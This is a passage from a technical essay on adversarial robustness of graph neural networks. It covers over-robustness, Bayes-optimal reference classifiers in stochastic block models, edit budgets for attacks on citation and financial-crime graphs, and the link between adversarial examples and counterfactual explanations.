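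A learned representation can show that the meaning is unchanged only as far as the network has learned what determines the true label, which is what an attack is supposed to test. For example, suppose the task is to count components, and a graph consists of a ring of 20 nodes and a ring of 25. Swapping one edge from each ring, as in the example with a–b and c–d, produces a single ring of 45, so the true label changes from 2 to 1. Every node still has two edges, so $\Lambda$ is 0. Every node has the same feature, so homophily is 1 before and after. These are also two of the graphs that structure2vec cannot tell apart, so a constraint on its representation would accept the swap too.

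A strict limit on changes to the representation can also exclude the failures researchers are looking for, because harmless edits that confuse the model often change the representation a lot. AHSG avoids this by letting the individual part $T$ change. This assumes that $T$ is unrelated to the true label, which needs evidence from outside the network. The check on artificial graphs provides some evidence, because the reference classifier doesn't use the GCN's vectors, but there is no such check for Cora.

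### Unnoticed edits and unchanged labels

Constraints on degrees and homophily are neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving meaning. Yuan and colleagues call them "necessary but not sufficient", but a very conspicuous edit that violates them can leave the true label unchanged.

| Edit | Would a check notice it? | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Add "david" to a paper on neural networks | yes, the word is new to the class | unchanged |
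| Add every missing edge inside a 20-node tree | yes, the degrees jump | unchanged (number of components) |
| Swap edges between two rings | no | changes from 2 to 1 |
| Link Alice to a fourth, similar applicant | no, in a large graph | changes from reject to approve |

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe unnoticeability as a proxy for an unchanged label. The proxy works well for images because people judge by eye both whether an image has been edited and what it shows. For graphs, researchers use a statistic to check whether an edit is noticeable, but the true label depends on something else, such as the text of a paper or a bank's lending rule.

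An operator who wants to know whether an attack would get past the fraud team needs to know what the team checks. Deciding whether the classifier made a mistake instead requires the true label after the edit, however odd the edited graph looks. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that combinatorial problems need no unnoticeability constraint, because the correct answer after an edit is known.

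## How often edits within budget change the true label

Nobody can determine the correct class of a Cora paper after an attacker has changed its citations, so nobody can count how often a budget or a statistical test allows edits that change the true label. Gosch and colleagues therefore used artificial graphs. If we know the random process that generated a graph, we can calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an edit, and compare a model's predictions with those classes.

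### Two ways to disagree with a reference classifier

Their definitions use a reference classifier $g$, which stands in for the true label when there is no gold standard. Let $f$ be the model under attack and $c$ the target node. An edited graph $\tilde G$ from the perturbation set is adversarial for $f$ at $c$ if

$$f(G,c)=g(G,c),\qquad g(\tilde G,c)=g(G,c),\qquad f(\tilde G,c)\neq g(G,c)$$

The model was right, the reference label stayed the same, and the model changed its answer anyway. The edited graph is an over-robust example if

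$$f(G,c)=g(G,c),\qquad g(\tilde G,c)\neq g(G,c),\qquad f(\tilde G,c)=g(G,c)$$

Here the model was also right at first, but it kept its answer when the reference label changed. With two classes, there are four possible outcomes for a node that the model classified correctly before the edit:

| | Reference label stays | Reference label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays | correct | over-robust |
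| Prediction changes | adversarial | correct |

The two definitions together then cover the same errors as the error-region criterion, with $g$ in place of the true label. With three or more classes, they miss errors where the edit changes the outputs of both $f$ and $g$, but to different classes.

Testing only for adversarial examples can't reveal the flaw in a classifier that gives every node the same class. An adversarial example requires a correct prediction that changes after the edit, and this classifier's predictions never change. The classifier is over-robust at every correctly classified node whose reference label an edit can change.

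The first definition applies Suggala and colleagues' definition for images to graphs. A forerunner of the second appears in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which calls such inputs invariance adversarial examples and has people label them. In one of the paper's images, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly invariant models still classify it as a 3.

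They also attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed images by hand within that limit, people gave 88% of the images a new label, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the old label even on images that now showed a different digit.

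Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always puts inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, we could classify any new input without error by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. This applies to distances between graphs as much as to distances between images.

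### A random graph with two classes

Gosch and colleagues generate their graphs with a contextual stochastic block model, which builds a graph one node at a time:

1. A fair coin decides whether the node belongs to class 0 or class 1.
2. The node's features come from a bell curve centred on $-\mu$ for class 0 and on $\mu$ for class 1, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction.
3. The node gets an edge to each earlier node with probability $p$ if the two share a class, and with probability $q$ if they don't.

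The distance between the two centres is $K\sigma$, so a larger $K$ makes the classes easier to tell apart by their features. At $K=0.1$ the two classes have almost the same features, and at $K=5$ their features hardly overlap. The graphs have 1,000 nodes with 21 features each, and $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$ give an average node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora.

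The experiment uses ten generated training graphs for each $K$ and adds 1,000 test nodes to each graph, one at a time. The task is to classify each new node given the classes of all the older nodes.

The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses whichever class is more probable given everything known. No other classifier makes fewer errors on average, so it is a natural choice for $g$. It still makes mistakes, however. At $K=1$ it classifies about 91.7% of new nodes correctly, because a node randomly assigned to class 1 can by chance get features and neighbours more typical of class 0.

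### The most likely class of one node

The Bayes-optimal classifier adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable class 1 is than class 0:

$$L=\frac{2\,\mu\cdot x_c}{\sigma^2}+(s-o)\log\frac{p}{q}+(\bar s-\bar o)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $x_c$ is the target node's feature vector, $s$ and $o$ are the numbers of its neighbours in class 1 and class 0, and $\bar s$ and $\bar o$ are the numbers of nodes in those classes that it has no edge to. The coin toss adds nothing to $L$ because it makes both classes equally likely. If $L$ is positive, class 1 is more likely.

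An edge to a class 1 node is $0.63/0.15=4.2$ times as probable if the node is also in class 1, so it shifts $L$ by $\log 4.2\approx1.435$. A missing edge shifts $L$ by only about 0.005, and with roughly 500 nodes in each class, the shifts from missing edges to the two classes nearly cancel. Adding an edge also removes one missing edge, so each edit shifts $L$ by 1.44 in total.

For a node in class 1, the features contribute $K^2/2$ on average, which is 0.5 at $K=1$, only about a third as much as one edge. The standard deviation is 1, so the features of many nodes favour the wrong class.

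Suppose a node in class 1 has average features, two neighbours in class 1 and one in class 0. The attacker adds edges to class 0:

| Added edges | Log-odds of class 1 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 + 1.44 = 1.94 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | −0.94 | 28% |

After the second edit, class 0 is more likely, so the evidence supports switching the prediction to class 0. An ordinary success rate still counts that switch as a successful attack.

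Deleting the two class-1 neighbours would have had the same effect. Gosch and colleagues prove that cutting edges within the class and adding edges to the other class changes the Bayes-optimal answer in the fewest edits. Each such edit shifts $L$ by the same amount regardless of the others, so the order doesn't matter. A node with average features that has $m$ more neighbours in its own class than in the other needs $m+1$ edits to change the answer.

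Attackers use the same two kinds of edit against neural networks. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses the block model to explain why cutting edges within communities and adding edges between them disturbs what a network computes. This makes success rates hard to interpret, because an attack that searches for the most damaging edits will tend to find the ones that also change the most likely class.

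### The share of nodes whose label can change

Gosch and colleagues connected each test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, then checked whether the Bayes-optimal answer had changed. The table gives the share of nodes for which it changed. The second and third columns give the Bayes-optimal classifier's accuracy when it uses only the features and when it also uses the edges.

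| $K$ | Features only | Features and edges | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | Degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
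| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

Dai and colleagues allowed only one deleted edge because they feared that deleting two would change the true label. At $K=1$, two edits can change the label of 25.7% of nodes, and one edit can still change it for 9.1%. With Nettack's budget of the node's degree plus two, the label can change for practically every node.

The large jump between the last two columns occurs because about 47% of nodes have no neighbour in the other class. If such a node gets as many new cross-class edges as it already has neighbours, the evidence from its edges balances and its features determine the label, which usually stays the same. If a node already had a neighbour in the other class, the same budget makes its edges favour that class by at least 2.88, and at $K=1$ fewer than one node in 100 has features strong enough to make up for that. A budget equal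 to the degree therefore changes the label of roughly the nodes that started with at least one cross-class neighbour. With two more edits, the edges of the remaining nodes also favour the other class by 2.88.

The shares fall from top to bottom because it takes more edges to outweigh better features. At $K=5$, the average features contribute 12.5, nearly as much as nine edges. An edit limit then reasonably guarantees that the label stays the same, but there is also little reason to use a graph, since the features alone give 99.3% accuracy.

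Gosch and colleagues describe these shares as lower bounds. They tried one edited graph per node, and when that graph leaves the label unchanged, another graph in the perturbation set may still change it. But by their own theorem, no other strategy changes the label with fewer edits, so their test should catch any change for nodes that the Bayes-optimal classifier originally classified correctly.

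Which nodes they counted probably matters more. They obtained the shares by attacking a model that uses only features. Calculating the shares from the formula for $L$, with only the nodes that both this model and the Bayes-optimal classifier get right, gives about 9%, 26% and 47% for one, two and three edits at $K=1$, which matches the table. These nodes have the clearest evidence of their class. When the same calculation includes all nodes, one edit can change the most likely class of about one in six.

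The result depends little on how the edits are chosen. At $K=1$, adding random edges to the other class changes the true label in 9.0%, 26.2% and 46.4% of cases. Nettack's edits change it in 9.1%, 24.8% and 43.6% of cases, and in 90.1% with a budget of degree plus two. Nettack generally changes the label slightly less often because it selects edges to fool a stand-in model, which sometimes means adding an edge to a node of the same class.

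Suppose no attacker with three edits can change a model's prediction at $K=1$, so the model is robust in the ordinary sense. These figures imply that it is wrong 47% of the time on the graphs that Gosch and colleagues built with three edits.

### Measuring over-robustness

To find out how much of a model's robustness is of this unwanted kind, Gosch and colleagues count how many edits each prediction survives and divide by the node's degree. The average over all test nodes is the model's conventional robustness, $R(f)$. A second average, $R(f,g)$, stops counting once the reference label changes. Over-robustness is the share of the first that the second leaves out:

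$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

The node in the worked example has degree 3, and its reference label changes at the second edit. With a budget of three edits, a model that ignores edges keeps the same prediction throughout, so its conventional robustness is $3/3$. Only the first edit preserves the reference label, so $R(f,g)$ is $1/3$ and over-robustness is 67%. For a model that changes its prediction at the second edit, conventional robustness and $R(f,g)$ are both $1/3$, so there is no over-robustness.

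The next table shows the results at $K=0.5$ with a budget equal to the degree. The weak attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are closest to the target's. Unlike Nettack, GR-BCD uses the gradients of the model under attack. GAT is a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
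| Features only | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GAT | 77.6% | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| GAT with label propagation | 86.7% | 20.5% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |

Under the weak attack, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness is over-robustness. This is close to the maximum possible here, 35.6%, which the features-only model reaches because no edge edit changes its prediction.

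Stronger attacks give lower figures because they flip the prediction sooner, usually before the reference label changes, so they mostly measure real robustness. The weak attack tends to change the reference label first, because it adds neighbours from the other class whose features are nearly the same as the target's. Each one shifts the Bayes-optimal log-odds by 1.44 whatever its features, because that classifier uses the neighbour's class. The GCN takes only features and edges as input, so such a neighbour hardly affects its output.

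Label propagation supplies the missing information. It starts with the known classes and repeatedly mixes each node's class scores with those of its neighbours:

$$F^{t}=\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)Y$$

$Y$ contains the known classes, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the neighbours get. To combine this with a GCN, the researchers put the GCN's predicted probabilities in the rows of $Y$ for nodes whose class is unknown. The target's result then depends on its neighbours' true classes, and over-robustness falls from 30.3% to 20.9%.

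Much of this improvement comes from the GCN being a poor classifier at $K=0.5$. Its accuracy is 71.5%, while the Bayes-optimal classifier reaches 90.3% with the same graph and the known labels. Label propagation raises the GCN's accuracy to 86.1%, so over-robustness and ordinary error shrink together. Gosch and colleagues write that adding label propagation has no negative effect on accuracy. This is nearly true, but at $K=5$, where the features alone nearly determine the label, it lowers the GCN's accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7%.

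In another test, the weak attack continued without a budget until each model changed its prediction. All the neural networks kept their original predictions well past the point where the reference label changed, and only label propagation did not.

The block model lacks the hubs of real networks, so Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiment with a generator in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Over-robustness was about the same. Because this generator produces power-law degrees, they could also apply Nettack's degree test, which made almost no difference to over-robustness. This is direct evidence that preserving the degree distribution does little to preserve the label.

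### Rankings under strong and weak attacks

Most researchers have no reference classifier. Whether they can still use ordinary robustness scores to judge which model is better depends on the attack.

To compare models fairly, Gosch and colleagues divide each model's label-preserving robustness by the most that is possible, the robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier itself:

$$R^{\text{adv}}=\frac{R(f,g)}{R(g)}$$

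With Nettack or GR-BCD, ranking the models by $R^{\text{adv}}$ gives nearly the same order as ranking them by conventional robustness. Under Nettack, a few models with adjacent ranks swap places, but only where their scores were close.

When the attack adds random edges to the other class, correcting for changed labels can reverse the ranking of models. Conventional robustness puts label propagation last by a wide margin at every $K$. After the correction, it is the most robust model for $K$ up to 0.5 and still competitive at $K=1$. It scored badly before the correction because it changed its predictions when the added edges justified the change, which happened often under the random attack. The ranking also changes under SGA, which uses a stand-in model as Nettack does but is a somewhat weaker attack.

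The usual reason to use strong attacks is that weak ones miss failures, but weak attacks also make models that ignore evidence look better. A strong attack keeps this from distorting the ranking of models, though its success rate can still include nodes whose true label changed.

A combined score, the harmonic mean of $R^{\text{adv}}$ and $1-R^{\text{over}}$, is high only if $R^{\text{adv}}$ is high and $R^{\text{over}}$ is low. None of the graph neural networks has the highest score at any $K$. The highest score belongs to label propagation alone, label propagation on top of a features-only model, or the features-only model alone, depending on how informative the features are.

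### Perfect robustness from ignoring edits

Edge edits cannot change the predictions of a features-only model, so defences against them should be compared with one. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* includes such a model as a baseline. A certificate that guarantees fewer correct predictions than this baseline is trivial, because ignoring the edges would do better. In the experiments on Cora-ML, an existing certification method fell below the baseline even before any attack.

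The baseline identifies models that gain robustness but lose too much accuracy. It can't detect a model that is accurate on the original graph but keeps its predictions when edits change the true labels. Detecting such a model would require a reference classifier, which work on guarantees generally doesn't use. For example, *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) treats any change in the prediction within the budget as a lack of robustness.

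*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a defence can achieve perfect robustness by ignoring edits if the test nodes are in the graph during training, as they usually are. The defence stores the original graph and uses it in place of whatever graph it receives at test time. It loses no accuracy, but the model learns nothing about which edits change the true label.

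Something similar happened in practice when they trained a flexible network on heavily attacked versions of Cora, using test-node labels predicted by a model that had used the clean graph. The network became almost perfectly robust by behaving like a features-only model and memorising which features went with which predicted label. To avoid this, they keep the test nodes out of the graph during training.

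The LR-BCD attack is the first to attack many nodes together while limiting edits both at each node and in the whole graph. The limit per node prevents the most extreme rewiring, but in the block model even one or two edits at a node can change its true label.

### Why the best classifier can also be the most robust

Under these definitions, accuracy and robustness do not conflict on satisfiability problems, where the correct answers are certain. Gosch and colleagues prove a version of this result for node classification, where even the best classifier sometimes errs.

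Let $\mathcal L(f)$ be the probability that $f$ misclassifies a new node. Let $\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)$ be the probability that an attacker can find an adversarial graph for it, and $\mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g)$ the probability that an over-robust example exists. Suppose we train a model by minimising

$$\mathcal L(f)+\lambda\big(\lambda_1\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g)\big)$$

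where the weights $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are zero or positive. If $g$ is Bayes-optimal, then every minimiser is Bayes-optimal too. However much weight we put on robustness, we don't have to give up any accuracy.

The proof is by contradiction. If a minimiser disagreed with $g$ on some share of new nodes, it would make more errors than $g$, because $g$ always picks the more likely class. And $g$ has no adversarial or over-robust examples, since it can't disagree with itself. So $g$ would have a smaller first term and zero for the other two, and the other model could not be a minimiser.

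The theorem has several assumptions:

- The reference classifier is Bayes-optimal.
- The set of models we choose from includes a Bayes-optimal one.
- Ties between classes have probability zero.
- The task is to classify one newly added node when the classes of all the others are known.

The result depends mainly on the first assumption. Suggala and colleagues, who proved the corresponding theorem for independent examples such as images, point out that a trade-off returns without it. If $g$ is a good classifier but not the best one, the first term pulls the model towards the best answer and the others pull it towards $g$.

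The second assumption may fail for common graph neural networks. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether these networks can represent the Bayes-optimal classifier. In their experiments, the GCN performed far worse than this classifier when edges mattered most, although poor training could also explain the gap.

The proof also requires $g$ to have a definite best answer on the edited graphs. It does in the block model, because every set of edges has a nonzero probability. In a real network, some edited graphs might never occur naturally, in which case the data would not determine their most likely class.

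Robustness does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer is as inaccurate as possible, but it counts as perfectly robust by these measures. It has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions require the model to be right before the edit.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that the overlap between classes limits how many predictions can be both correct and certified. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the usual definition of robustness requires a classifier to give one label throughout an input's neighbourhood. If the most likely class changes within that neighbourhood, no classifier can meet this requirement and also be correct everywhere.

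### Cora-ML has no reference classifier

Nobody knows the process that generates real citation graphs, so Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness on Cora-ML. They instead measured a related quantity, the number of edges to papers on one other topic needed to change a GCN's prediction. They chose the papers that looked most similar to the target, as in the weak attack, and stopped after 128 edges.

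For most papers, the GCN's prediction stayed the same even after several times as many edits as the paper had links. Predictions for papers with a single link withstood a median of more than ten added links. When the researchers gave the model only 20 labelled papers per topic, as is common in practice, predictions for papers with one link withstood more than 40 added links on average if the new neighbours all came from the topic that took the most links to change the prediction.

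In the block model with $K$ at most 3, the reference label changes, on average, after no more edits than the node has edges. If Cora-ML were similar, most of the GCN's robustness there would be over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues conjecture over-robustness only for the most robust quarter of predictions, and suspect that the least robust quarter explains why attacks on GCNs succeed.

With most papers labelled, label propagation's predictions again changed more easily than the GCN's, after less than half as many edits. Label propagation was only slightly less accurate, at 84.0% compared with 87.1% for the GCN. Adding it to the GCN reduced the number of extremely robust predictions and left accuracy almost the same, at 86.7%.

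This evidence is suggestive but indirect. If a paper's text is enough to determine its topic, then ten misleading citations should not change its label, and a model that keeps its prediction is correct. The experiment can't distinguish this case from over-robustness, because it measures only when the prediction changes, not when it should. Label propagation changes its prediction after fewer added citations, but this doesn't resolve the question because the method ignores the text completely.

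The evidence on where Cora falls between $K=0.1$ and $K=5$ is mixed. The edges clearly help, since the model that ignored them in Chen and colleagues' experiments was much less accurate than the best defence. But a model trained on features alone may score low because it has too few training examples rather than because the text contains too little information.

The two-class block model may also understate how easily edges can outweigh features. It matches Cora's average number of links within and between classes, but Cora has seven classes. If the links between classes were spread evenly over six other classes of equal size, a link to any particular one would be much rarer, and each link would shift the log-odds by about 3.2 instead of 1.44. Features would then have to be more than twice as informative to offset the same edits.

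### The class that was drawn and the class that is most likely

One objection is that, even in the artificial graphs, edits in a sense never change the true label. Each node's class was chosen at random before the node had any edges, and it isn't chosen again when an attacker adds edges later. The edits can change only which class is most likely given the graph, which the Bayes-optimal classifier calculates by assuming that the edges arose naturally.

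That assumption can change the answer. In the worked example, the attacked node has two neighbours in class 1 and three in class 0, and the Bayes-optimal classifier now predicts class 0. Suppose we know that an attacker added exactly two edges to random nodes of the opposite class. If the node is in class 1, the attacker added two of the three class-0 neighbours, which can happen in three ways. If it is in class 0, the attacker added both class-1 neighbours, which can happen in only one way, so knowing about the attack favours class 1 by a factor of 3.

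The remaining edges favour class 0, because a node is 4.2 times as likely to have three neighbours of its own class as to have two of its own and one of the other. The features favour class 1 by a factor of about 1.65. Altogether the odds are $3\times1.65/4.2\approx1.2$ to 1 for class 1, or about 54%. So the best answer is class 1 if we know about the attack, but class 0 if we assume the graph is unedited.

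A separate line of research on block models treats the drawn class as the true one even after edges change. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024) surveys algorithms that recover the original communities after an adversary has corrupted some of the edges. In one version, the adversary may change any edge that touches a fixed share of the nodes, and an algorithm can still achieve the best possible accuracy if the communities are distinct enough. A method succeeds in this setting if it keeps the old class despite misleading edges, but it may be over-robust by the definition of Gosch and colleagues.

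The recovery algorithms need most of the graph to be intact, so they are little help for a single node whose few edges an attacker has replaced. But the disagreement is about what the label means, and it also affects other work that uses the same reference classifier. When Yuan and colleagues report that most nodes kept their correct label after their attack, they mean that the reference classifier, treating the edited graph as genuine, still picks the class originally drawn for those nodes.

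Whether that is the right standard depends on what the new edges represent. A model should take new citations into account if the paper really has started citing work from another field, but not if somebody has inserted false citations into the database, so the correct answer for the same two edits differs between these cases.

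## When a changed prediction is a real failure

An attack exposes a real failure if the model's new answer is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on how the graph relates to the label.

In some tasks, the graph determines the label. The number of connected components depends only on the edges, and the loan rule depends only on an applicant's income and number of connections. An edit to the graph can therefore change the correct label, and we can calculate whether it did.

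The graph can also be evidence about the label. In a citation graph, papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so a paper's citations help us guess its topic, which is already determined by its text. Editing the citations changes how good that guess is without changing the topic.

The edit may also have no bearing on the true label. For example, a fraudster is still a fraudster no matter how many creditworthy people accept their friend requests.

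Whether a link is evidence depends on the case. For example, a borrower's friendships usually carry some information about the borrower, but not when a fraudster picks friends to raise a credit score.

An edit limit therefore means different things on different tasks. If the graph determines the label, the limit is a poor proxy for whether the correct label has stayed the same. For example, when the label is the number of connected components, deleting one edge can change it, while adding hundreds of edges can leave it unchanged. It is better to calculate the correct label for the edited graph.

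If the graph is evidence of a node's class, limiting the number of edits limits how much of that evidence an attacker can remove or fake. In the two-class block model of Gosch and colleagues, each edit shifts the log-odds by 1.44, so a node's most likely class cannot change if its original log-odds exceed 1.44 times the number of edits. A node with log-odds of 1.94 can withstand one edit, and a node with 4.5 can withstand three. A limit based on these log-odds would depend on a node's features as well as its degree.

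If the true label stays the same however the graph is edited, the limit on edits measures the attacker's effort and risk of detection. An attack with a thousand edits is as valid as an attack with one, but it takes more work and is easier to detect.

### Money launderers who reroute their own payments

In money laundering detection, an attacker can alter a payment without changing its true label. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, attack a model that labels each payment in a simulated banking dataset as licit or illicit. The attacker may redirect an illicit payment to another criminal account, meaning one that sends or receives at least one illicit payment. The attacker cannot change the sender, the payment's other details, or any licit payment. A redirected payment still moves money between criminal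 accounts, so it is still illicit.

The researchers measured PR-AUC, which is high if the model ranks illicit payments above licit ones. The attack lowered it by up to a fifth when the launderers could reroute up to half of the illicit payments, and by less than 5% when they rerouted at most 5%. Random rerouting lowered it much less. Fine-tuning the model on attacked graphs reduced the drop from the attack to about what random rerouting had caused in the original model.

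Changed predictions are real failures when launderers cause them by rerouting their own payments. The budget is then naturally read as the share of those payments that the launderers must reroute. This budget does not account for the need to pay particular recipients. A launderer who owes a supplier cannot instead pay whichever criminal would change the model's prediction most. The attacker also knows the model's parameters, so this is a worst case.

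The same paper has a second experiment in which the graph determines the label. The model must recognise whether an account belongs to a pattern such as a ring of five or six payments, and the attacker may redirect up to 10% of all edges. Redirecting 10% of edges at random has a 47% chance of breaking any given ring of six, so some accounts will no longer be in their ring.

The average score fell from 99% to 80%, with some of the largest drops on rings of five and six. The formula for the attack compares predictions with the original labels. If the experiment did the same, it marked models wrong for correctly predicting that a ring was broken, and adversarial training, which raised the attacked score to about 88%, partly trained them to keep predicting rings that no longer existed. Recomputing the labels after the attack would show which changed predictions were errors. A penalty that keeps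 the total number of two- and three-payment rings steady isn't enough, because the rings can end up with different members.

### What real attackers can edit

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, object that real attackers can't edit whichever nodes they like. On a social network, attackers usually control a few bot accounts and are unlikely to get into a celebrity's account. Ma, Ding and Mei therefore limit how many nodes the attacker may alter and how many connections each of those nodes may have. The attacker can see the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions, and changes node features rather than edges.

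The graph alone is enough to choose good nodes. For a GCN, the expected effect of altering a node is proportional to a sum over all starting nodes of the chance that a random walk ends there, with one step per layer. In the five-paper graph with edges P–Q, P–R, Q–R, R–S and S–T, this sum for two layers is 1.28 for R and 1.09 for S. If R is off limits because it has the most links, the attacker can use S and lose only about 15% of the effect. (On real graphs, Ma and colleagues found that picking nodes by this score alone raised the loss a lot but the number of errors much less, so they also spread the chosen nodes out.)

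Fraudsters often work in groups. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulate gangs that hide fake news, spam reviews or false insurance claims by injecting nodes, since altering existing links takes privileged access. A fake story is still fake when more accounts promote it, so the labels stay fixed here too. The researchers limit how many nodes and edges the gangs can add because a very large attack would be easy and highly noticeable.

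The next table gives the share of the gangs' nodes that three fraud detectors misclassified before and after the attack, which the attacker planned using an ordinary GCN.

| Detector | Fake news | Spam reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

The first number in each cell also matters because it is the miss rate without an attack. For CARE-GNN on the gangs' fake news, that rate was already 48%, so the attack caused only the rise from there to 88%.

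Even this attacker may have too much freedom. An edge in the news graph means that the same users tweeted two stories, and an edge in the insurance graph stands for a relationship that domain experts defined. A gang can add such an edge only indirectly, by getting the same users to tweet both stories or by filing a claim that really has the relationship.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) also mentions attackers with a few bot accounts, and adds the example of Wikipedia hoaxes that link to genuine articles. But in its experiments, the attacker has complete access to the data and changes 10% of the edges, about 543 links in Cora. With these edits at test time, Metattack lowered the accuracy of LLaGA, a language model that receives the graph as extra input, from 89% to 44%.

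An attacker who controls a few bots cannot rewrite 543 citations between other people's papers. The changed predictions may still be real errors, because the papers' text stayed the same. An experiment can therefore show that a model is wrong without showing that anyone could exploit it.

### An objection to reference classifiers

The most likely class can differ from the true one, which is a serious problem in fraud detection. Once a fraudster has enough honest friends, the reference classifier labels the fraudster honest, and a model that gives the same label counts as correct.

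The reply is that no model with the same evidence could do better on average, so we can hardly count a wrong prediction as a failure when the evidence was misleading.

However, that average is over nodes that the block model generates, without tampering. We can test the effect of tampering on nodes with a single edge, at $K=1$, where features are weak evidence of class. Suppose an attacker picks some of these nodes at random and makes sure that each one's only edge leads to the other class.

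| Share of single-edge nodes attacked | Reference classifier | Features only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 69% |
| 10% | 76% | 69% |
| 20% | 69% | 69% |
| All | 17% | 69% |

If fewer than about a fifth of these nodes are under attack, the reference classifier does better than one that ignores the edges. Above that share, ignoring the edges is better, so the reply fails. A classifier that took the frequency of attacks into account could do better than both by giving the edges less weight.

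If every edge were false, a model could always be right by treating each edge as evidence of the opposite, but attackers who noticed this would stop changing the edges. An edge that the attacker can always choose after seeing the model is therefore not reliable evidence.

Research on community detection has found that chosen edits can do harm even when they look helpful. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) studies an adversary who may only add edges within communities and delete edges between them. Without the adversary, an algorithm can place nodes better than chance if

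$$k(1-2\varepsilon)^2>1$$

where $k$ is the average degree and $\varepsilon$ is the share of edges between communities. For some graphs that meet this condition, the adversary's "helpful" edits make the task impossible. The paper also proves that such an adversary can't prevent recovery if the left-hand side is above some larger constant and the graph is dense enough.

In the block model of Gosch and colleagues, the left-hand side is about 1.5, and the graphs are too sparse for that guarantee. The comparison is loose because their classifier also uses features and the other nodes' classes, while these results concern edges alone. According to *On the Robustness of Spectral Algorithms for Semirandom Stochastic Block Models* (2024), methods based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, reach the theoretical limit for splitting a graph into two planted halves even against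 this adversary.

A model can be excused for following misleading links when tampering is rare, but it is still wrong if it labels a fraudster as legitimate. Comparing the model with the reference classifier can show whether better training would have helped or whether it needs other evidence, such as when each link appeared.

### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers who want a counterfactual explanation, like the one for Alice's loan, search for much the same edits as attackers do. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the fewest deletions that change a prediction:

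$$\min_{\tilde G}\ |E\setminus\tilde E|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde G,c)\neq f(G,c),\quad \tilde E\subseteq E$$

This problem allows only deletions, but is otherwise nearly the same as the one MiBTack solves as an attack. There is no equivalence indicator, so the true label may change or stay the same. A later paper, *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), uses a similar definition and calls the trained network the "oracle". Papers on attacks normally use that word only for whatever supplies the true label.

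Because counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap, researchers dispute whether they are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent, and that an explanation feels different because people can interpret its terms. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and derive upper limits on how far apart the methods' solutions can be.

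Freiesleben (2020) argues convincingly in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For example, if the task is to count the connected pieces of a graph, deleting an edge that splits one piece in two changes the prediction, and the new prediction is correct.

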